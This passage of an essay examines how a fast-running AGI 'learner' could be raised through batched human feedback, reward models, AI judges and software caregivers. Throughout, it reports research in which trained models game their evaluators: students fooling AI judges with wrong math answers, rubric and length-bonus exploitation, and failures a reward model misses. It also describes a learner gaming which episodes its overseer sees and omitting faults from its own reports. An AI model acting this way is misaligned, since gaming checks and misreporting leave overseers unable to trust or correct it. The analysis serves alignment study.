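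Later work found more mixed effects. *Effects of International Labour Migration on the Mental Health and Well-Being* reviewed 30 studies of children whose parents had gone abroad. Overall, these children were more depressed and lonely than other children, but results differed between regions and sometimes within them. Only the studies from the Americas and South Asia found purely negative effects. The effects seemed to depend on which parent had left and what the local culture expected.

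These children usually live with a grandmother or an aunt who answers them within a second or two, goes to the school and notices when they lie. They are missing a particular person, whereas a learner that got all its human guidance in batches would have no adult responding in time. If the comparison is biased, it probably makes batching look better than it would be. The studies also don't isolate the effect of late guidance, because most compare children whose parents had left with children whose parents hadn't, without separating parents who phoned every evening from parents who came home once a year.

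### Choosing what the caregiver sees

However well a batch works, it can only contain responses to things the caregiver has seen. At normal playback speed, she sees this share of the learner's life:

*share seen = number of people watching at any time ÷ s*

At *s* = 1,000, one person watching around the clock sees 1/1,000 of the childhood. If she works an eight-hour shift each day, she sees 1/3,000 and would need 54 years of shifts to watch all of it. Summaries help, but she could still fall behind. If a program wrote one page about each subjective day and she read each page in two minutes, she would need 219 hours to read about a childhood that lasts 158 hours by the clock.

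So someone or something has to choose what she sees. The simplest rule is to pick moments at random. This gives her a fair picture of what the learner is usually like, but she will miss almost everything rare. If she sees a random thousandth of the learner's life, the chance that she sees a given kind of act at least once is:

*chance = 1 − 0.999^(number of times the learner does it)*

| Times the learner does it | Chance that she sees it at least once |
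|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If the learner snatched things every day, the caregiver would find out within a few subjective years. But she would almost certainly miss its first serious lie, or the afternoon it stood up for a playmate the others were tormenting. A parent would probably want to respond to those moments most.

Random viewing also makes disapproval rare, which weakens it. If a frown follows only one snatch in a thousand, it has to be a thousand times as unpleasant as the toy is enjoyable before snatching stops being worthwhile. Harsher punishment does suppress behavior more in laboratories, but a caregiver who relied on it would have to terrify the learner over a toy. Moffitt also describes animal experiments in which occasional punishment made a behavior more persistent, as long as the behavior was still sometimes rewarded.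 The caregiver would do better to respond to the habit as a whole, telling the learner that she minds every snatch, including those she didn't see. It is less certain whether the learner would apply this to related acts, since Moffitt found no research on whether punishing one act suppresses a whole class of them.

Developers could instead make the workload manageable by using a program to search the recordings for moments that matter. A subjective year takes almost nine hours by the clock, and she could watch 200 half-minute clips from it in 100 minutes. But the program's choices would affect what she thought of the learner. Suppose the learner shares 900 times and snatches 100 times in one year, and the program sends her all 100 snatches but only 100 of the times it shared. The learner would appear to her to snatch half the time, when it actually does so a tenth of the time, and she may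 correct it so firmly that it becomes afraid to touch anything.

Statisticians have a standard remedy for this:

*estimated number of acts = number seen ÷ chance of selection*

Each time the caregiver sees the learner share, she should count it as nine. This works only if every kind of act has some known chance of reaching her, because she can't multiply what the program never selects. The program might easily recognize snatching and shouting but miss a group of learners who are polite and never invite one member to play. Her silence about the exclusion would then look like approval. The developers could guard against this by always including some random moments in the batch, which wouldn't catch a single event but should eventually expose a common one.

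A learner that wants approval would also discover which episodes the program selects for the caregiver. If the program selects episodes where a playmate cries, the learner has a reason to become kinder, but also a reason to pick on playmates who don't cry. The more the program filters, the more the learner's upbringing depends on the program's criteria for what matters.

The learner itself is the other obvious source. Parents learn most of what happens at school from their children, and a learner could prepare its own account of the past 2.7 years, with questions. It knows its history far better than any filter could, but it has a reason to leave things out and can't ask about mistakes it hasn't noticed. Its playmates could contribute too, though the caregiver would hear mainly from those who liked to complain. Combining these sources with random clips would let her check one against another.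 A trained reward model could watch everything, but she would then be handing over the judging as well as the choice of what to review.

### What a late batch can and can't do

Batching works best for information. A fact about how people live, or a reason for a rule, is still true after 2.7 subjective years, and the learner can go back to it as often as it likes. Batching works poorly for conversation. A child who asks "why?" five times in a row can reach the underlying reason in a minute. With one exchange per clock day, the fifth answer would arrive after almost 14 subjective years. A good caregiver would try to answer the next four questions in advance, as a textbook writer does, though she would have to guess what this particular learner would find confusing.

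The usefulness of batched guidance for reinforcement depends on the learner's age. Before the learner can recognize a past act as its own, a late frown is just an unpleasant event unless engineers use replay or restored states to link it to the act. Once the learner can, the caregiver can name the act and react to it. She should also correct gradually to avoid overshooting.

Researchers have tested the formative role least. The bandit proofs assume that the learner's aims never change, the language-model experiments score answers to reasoning problems, and most studies of migrant families measure distress. There is a case for optimism, because Byrnes's Approval Reward depends on somebody thinking about this learner in particular, and a batch of careful comments is good evidence that somebody has been. The mothers in the replay experiments were smiling at something else, but this caregiver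 has spent her day watching the learner's life. The delay may not spoil the effect, since people can treasure a letter that took months to arrive.

But they usually treasure it because they already love the person who wrote it. A learner that knew its caregiver only through batches would have no such history with her. It would also be hearing about itself as it was years ago, so even warm and accurate praise might feel meant for someone else. This is another reason to give the youngest learners live contact and leave batches until later.

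They could also combine batches with the slower schedules. If a caregiver had 41 minutes for each of the learner's subjective days and spent half of that time watching recordings while it was paused, she would see about 1.4% of its day. That is 14 times as much as someone would see by watching around the clock while it ran at full speed. She could spend the other half talking to it about what she had seen, and nothing in the batch would be more than a day old.

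## Recorded and artificial caregivers that keep the learner's pace

Developers could also keep the learner at full speed and replace the human caregiver with a stand-in caregiver that keeps the learner's pace. The stand-in could be a recording, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would judge an act) or another AI. At *s* = 1,000, it could keep the learner company through the 333 subjective days of a human caregiver's night.

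### Learning by watching

Byrnes thinks that people pick up more of their social behavior from watching others than from interacting with them. He doubts that an upbringing could leave out interaction entirely, but suspects that interaction could be a small part of it. If so, an AGI might learn mostly from online videos, which engineers can speed up. At *s* = 1,000, an hour of video would take 3.6 seconds. Developers could also reuse the same videos for every attempt, whereas a team that raised a learner on 5,000 hours of live conversation would need another 5,000 hours to start again.

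Watching can be active. A viewer chooses what to pay attention to, tries to predict what the person on the screen will do next, and can later practice what they saw.

Ordinary videos show plenty of bad behavior, so Byrnes suggests that people label which characters deserve admiration. In his account of imitation, people who admire someone tend to like what that person does, copy it and take on the person's values. They may deliberately do the opposite of what someone annoying does. A parent can only hope that her child admires the right people, but programmers might be able to set an AGI's admiration directly, by adjusting how its model of the world rates each character. Byrnes doesn't know whether this would work.

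One difficulty is that the labels apply to whole people. If a nurse in a hospital drama is brave and kind but lies to her sister, a learner that admires her may copy the lie as well. Labeling each act separately would take people far more time.

Byrnes supports his view with the work of David Lancy, an anthropologist who studies childhood. In *Teaching*, Lancy argues that teaching in the modern sense has been very rare across history and cultures, and that children don't seem to need it to absorb a culture. They learn by observing, imitating, playing and helping. *Ethnographic Perspectives on Culture Acquisition* (Lancy, 2016) cites Barbara Rogoff's research among the Highland Maya, where local observers identified only six occasions of teaching in 1,708 observations of nine-year-olds.

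Anthropologists disagree about how common teaching is among hunter-gatherers. Boyette and Hewlett's review found some studies in which teaching was rare or absent and others in which it was one of several ways that children learned. The findings depend partly on whom researchers ask and watch. Asabano parents in Papua New Guinea said in interviews that their children learned almost entirely from parental teaching, but fieldwork suggested that the children learned mostly on their own. Among the Hadza of Tanzania and the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo, children often teach each other, which researchers would miss if they studied only parents.

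Even if Lancy is right, a village differs from a video library because the people whom village children watch can also see the children. Prosocial World (2014) describes children who learn by helping their mothers with gardening, housework and younger siblings, and by copying the slightly older children who look after them. A girl who spills the water she is carrying home sees her mother's reaction, even though nobody has given her a lesson. Lancy's evidence that children can learn without much instruction doesn't show that they can learn without anyone responding to them.

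Lancy also notes that when adults do teach, it is mostly to manage the child's behavior, not to pass on survival skills. That sounds a lot like what the upbringing approach needs caregivers for. But Byrnes sees little overlap between controlling children and training them to behave well as adults. His view seems right for a mother who tells a toddler to be quiet, but less so for a father who makes his son apologize for taking the bicycle.

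The experiments with children give recordings limited support. The babies in Kuhl's study and the toddlers in Roseberry's learned from live people but not from recordings, while preschoolers in another study did just as well with a video that only appeared to respond. So recordings would probably suit an older learner better. But these experiments tested sounds, words and stories, which a learner could take in from a screen without coming to care what anyone thought of it. The people in the recordings have never heard of this learner, so their smiles wouldn't count for Byrnes's Approval Reward. The learner could imagine the approval of a character it admired, but nobody on the screen would correct it when it guessed wrong.

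Aydin and colleagues hope that a recorded upbringing in text could build values into a model so deeply that it couldn't function without them. They offer this as an idea to explore and haven't tested it.

### A network that answers in a person's place

A reward model can respond to the learner's own acts, which a recording can't. To make one, engineers show a caregiver two clips of the learner and ask which she prefers. They then train a network to give each clip a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts her choice:

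*chance that she prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))*

The network scores two clips, A and B, and uses the scores to predict how likely the caregiver is to prefer A. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A leads by two points. After training on enough of her comparisons, the network can score clips she has never seen. Engineers can then use the score as a reward or connect it to an animated face that smiles and frowns.

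This takes surprisingly little of the caregiver's time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more comparisons helped. At a minute each, 2,000 comparisons would take a caregiver 33 hours. The 90,000 used in some of the paper's main experiments would take 1,500 hours, less than a third of the 5,000 hours in the earlier example of live interaction.

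The trouble starts when a learner trains against the network for a long time. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues had a large reward model play the part of the human and treated its scores as the truth. It compared pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a language model learned to please the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The true score roughly followed this curve:

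*true score = d × (α − β × log d)*

Here *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its original behavior, α reflects the early benefit of training, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors erode that benefit. The score peaks when log *d* reaches α ÷ β − 1 and returns to zero when log *d* reaches α ÷ β, so a model that moves about 2.7 times the best distance loses everything it gained. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show how a network trained on a real caregiver's judgments would go wrong.

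A reward model is most reliable when it scores behavior similar to what it was trained on. Training pushes the learner toward whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favor answers containing apologies. If a caregiver was pleased whenever the learner apologized for snatching, a reward model trained on the caregiver's reactions could easily learn the same preference, and the learner might then keep snatching and apologizing.

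Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks every act correctly. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that even a middling score for a bad act can slow a learner down, because the act still scores higher than most of what the learner does. A learner that got mild approval for sharing only its broken toys might go on doing that for a long time.

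A fast learner would find such errors sooner in clock time. At *s* = 1,000, a learner that does something new every two subjective seconds tries 14.4 million things while its caregiver sleeps for eight hours.

In recent experiments, language models often act as the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school math problems. A judge saw each solution, but not the correct answer, and the student got a reward when the judge thought the solution was right. This is what happened to a student with half a billion weights over 150 training steps:

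| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The students learned to write convincing solutions. The largest Qwen judge accepted one in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures and every step is clear, but the total is given as 31 instead of 41. A student with 1.5 billion weights improved by 5.4 percentage points when Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, so it could have learned more from a better teacher. Within the same family of models, larger judges were harder to fool. These models are small, and checking a math answer is easier than checking whether a model is kind.

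An average can also hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots that succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, while one failure that the reward model didn't detect also became more common. A caregiver who checked only whether the learner was behaving better overall wouldn't notice such a failure.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that answers can become formulaic even when a separate, trusted judge rates them highly. In one case, 94% of a model's answers began with the same line. A learner might similarly discover one comforting sentence that works on every crying playmate and stop noticing what each of them is crying about. The paper also found that in seven of eight comparisons, judges that gave an immediate verdict produced better results than judges that reasoned first, which is good news for anyone who needs a fast stand-in.

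Developers can retrain a reward model on fresh human judgments, much as companies already do for chatbots in weekly rounds. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows exploitation of the model, but each round helps less than the last. Each round also needs people, and the learner keeps training while they work unless somebody pauses it.

### Written rules and AI teachers

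A reward model only gives scores, but an AI caregiver could also explain itself, answer questions and remember what the learner did yesterday. People would have to tell it what to teach, for example in writing. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers according to a list of written principles, and developers train on its choices instead of human ones. However long people take to write the list, the AI applies it as fast as its hardware allows.

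But a learner can exploit written rules too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give medical advice, using a cheap AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first both judges' scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than it had been at step 240.

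As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tested ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. In science, where the decline was steeper, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by about seven points. The score still fell by at least 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. An AI caregiver that focused on different things on different days might also be harder to manipulate, but the learner could still get around it eventually.

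Researchers have also had AI models teach language models that learn from about as many words as a child might hear while growing up. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In 2025 the contest added an interaction track, in which a larger model could correct or grade the student model's writing.

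The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), trained a student model on 900 million words, counting repeats, and then had it write 331,200 stories from the same fairy-tale opening. A teacher model graded each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The researchers also started the storytelling with student models that had trained on less text. For one trained on 90 million words, storytelling practice with a million words of input raised the grades as much as training on another 410 million words would have.

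This evidence for interaction is weaker than it sounds, because the same teacher trained the students and graded them. The reward also included a bonus for length, and the student that had read least learned to exploit it by writing long stories that the teacher graded close to zero. On the contest's broader tests, the winning model scored 37.6, barely ahead of the organizers' interactive model at 37.3. The best model trained on text alone scored 43.5, but it had a different design, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction with a teacher isn't yet as effective as ordinary reading.

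Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tried to teach conversation. When they asked one small model what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and drifted into a one-sided argument. A large model then rewrote such replies, and the student trained to prefer the rewritten versions. Its language became more grammatical and coherent, but it still struggled with relevant back-and-forth conversation. Having the teacher adjust its language to the student's level, as parents do with children, added little. Neither group gave its students social drives, so the experiments can't show whether a learner would come to care about an AI teacher.

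An AI caregiver also has to speak fast enough for the learner. If Kimi K2.6 spoke at its 2026 speed on Cerebras chips, a learner at *s* = 1,000 would hear about 44 words per subjective minute, less than a third of the normal rate. The learner would wait longer if the caregiver thought before speaking. The much smaller GPT-OSS-120B could speak about 200 words per subjective minute at the same *s*. Developers might have to choose between a capable caregiver that talks slowly and a simpler one that keeps up. They could also lower *s* to about 300, where Kimi would speak at a normal pace.

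### A family made of software

In a 2011 post, Cannell went further and suggested simulating the whole household. He imagined an artificial brain that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that it lives through a year about every 30 seconds. A small group of such minds would grow up in a virtual world that recreates an ordinary human childhood. People would watch from outside and play many of the characters. The young minds wouldn't learn that their world was simulated until the designers thought they were ready.

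People couldn't play those parts at that speed. An 18-year childhood would last nine and a half minutes of real time. If the person playing the mother took 0.2 seconds to answer a question, the child would wait 2.3 subjective days, and a one-second "good morning" would last more than 11. Generating the scenery fast enough would also be a problem, as Cannell noticed in another context. Refreshing the world 60 times per subjective second would require 60 million images per real second, which no graphics chip could produce.

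In Cannell's story, a mysterious character shows the grown mind how to speed up, so perhaps the childhood runs at human speed and the acceleration comes later. That would make the scenario consistent and let people play the family, but the childhood would take 18 years. If the childhood has to be fast, software must play everyone who talks to the learner face to face.

People might still be able to play relatives who live far away. At *s* = 1,000, a subjective month lasts 44 minutes, which is enough time to read a letter and write a thoughtful answer. A small team working in shifts could play a grandmother who writes every month for 18 years. The team would write 216 letters in 6.6 days, and the learner would have no reason to find her slow, because letters normally take a while. At Cannell's speed, the team would have less than three seconds for each letter.

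### Checking the caregiver

A software caregiver can pass on good values only if it judges and behaves according to them. If developers already knew how to give an AI those values reliably, they could give them directly to the learner and skip the childhood. If they don't know how, they have to raise the caregiver too, which requires another caregiver with the same problem. People would also have two artificial minds to understand instead of one.

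The regress isn't necessarily fatal, because a caregiver could have an easier job than the learner. It may only have to recognize cruelty between playmates, while the learner will have to behave well in situations that nobody has thought of. A caregiver could also be much less capable than the adult that the learner will become, just as human parents can raise children who outdo them.

Developers could also build the caregiver once, freeze it, test it for as long as they liked, and use it to raise every later learner. They might spend about 215 days raising the first learner among people, then use frozen copies of it to raise the others. A careful team would lose those months only once, which would ease Byrnes's worry about competition.

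Checking one caregiver should take far less work than supervising a whole childhood. If someone reviews *n* of its responses, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong, a standard rule in statistics gives 95% confidence that:

*share of bad responses < about 3 ÷ n*

A stand-in that responded 800 times per subjective day would give about 5.3 million responses over an 18-year childhood. At one minute per response, a person would need nearly 88,000 hours to review them all. Reviewing a sample of 10,000 would take only 167 hours, and if all of them were good, the true share of bad responses would probably be below 0.03%.

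A share of 0.03% would still allow almost 1,600 bad responses in a childhood. If these were scattered, they would hardly matter, since human parents must make many more mistakes. But the learner gets more reward where the caregiver errs in its favor, so it will tend to return to those situations. The people testing the caregiver would also have tested the wrong situations, because the learner hadn't yet found the ones where the caregiver errs.

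Wang's results show how large this effect can be. The seven-billion-weight judge accepted 16% of the smallest student's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% in the last third of the run. The judge hadn't changed, but the student had learned to give the kinds of wrong answers the judge couldn't spot. A certificate issued on the first day would therefore have been out of date by the end of the run.

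So people would have to keep checking the caregiver against what the learner was currently doing. They could take the role of the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' work. Developers could pause the learner every few subjective weeks, have people judge some recent episodes without seeing the caregiver's verdicts, and continue only if the two mostly agreed. This would take much less time than raising the learner by hand, but the checks would still run at human speed. Checking the caregiver once is easier than constant supervision mainly when the learner isn't searching for the caregiver's mistakes, and a learner trained by reward is searching for them.

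Freezing the caregiver causes another problem, because its approval counts only if it gets to know the learner. A frozen network could consult saved notes about the learner, as chatbots can. But to really get to know the learner, a brain-like caregiver would have to change its own connections, and it could then drift just as fast as the learner. If developers restored it to its tested state every night, it would forget the learner each time.

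A mistake in a copied caregiver would also spread further than a parent's, because every learner raised by the same caregiver would share its blind spots. Human parents make different mistakes, so their children can notice one another's odd ideas. Developers could use several artificial caregivers built in different ways, though they would have to check each one.

### From the stand-in to people

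The developers wanted the learner to care about people. If the stand-in works, and the learner grows up loving it and wanting its approval, the learner might still have met hardly any people.

Byrnes's account of admiration suggests how the affection could carry over to human beings. If the stand-in plainly cared about them, the learner might want to be someone who cared about them too. Children can feel close to a grandparent abroad whom they know mostly from their parents' stories. The stand-in could tell similar stories about the human caregivers, read out their letters and prepare the learner for visits.

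The learner might instead become attached to the kind of thing that raised it. Its stand-in caregiver answers within seconds and remembers everything the learner says, so people would seem slow and forgetful. Copying a real caregiver's face and voice might help, although in Chiang's story Andro's copies accept a familiar face for only a few hours.

No experiment has tested this directly, because nobody has built an artificial learner with human-like social drives. The BabyLM students were trained to earn good grades from their teachers, and the students in Wang's experiments to earn them from a judge. Researchers don't know whether a learner would bond with a stand-in, much less whether the bond would make it treat strangers better. They could start to find out by raising one group of learners with people and another with software, both at human speed (*s* = 1), then comparing how each group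 treats strangers when it thinks nobody is watching. If a bond with software didn't carry over to strangers at human speed, it probably wouldn't at a thousand times that.

Developers would also have to decide what to tell the learner. Cannell's designers keep the simulation secret until the minds are ready. A learner that has come to value honesty would then discover that the people it was supposed to care about had deceived it about its whole family. Telling the learner the truth from the beginning would avoid this, but the learner would then know that the person who seemed to love it was a program that people had tested and approved. Many children grow fond of characters they know aren't real, but it is much harder to say whether a learner would accept correction from one for 18 years.
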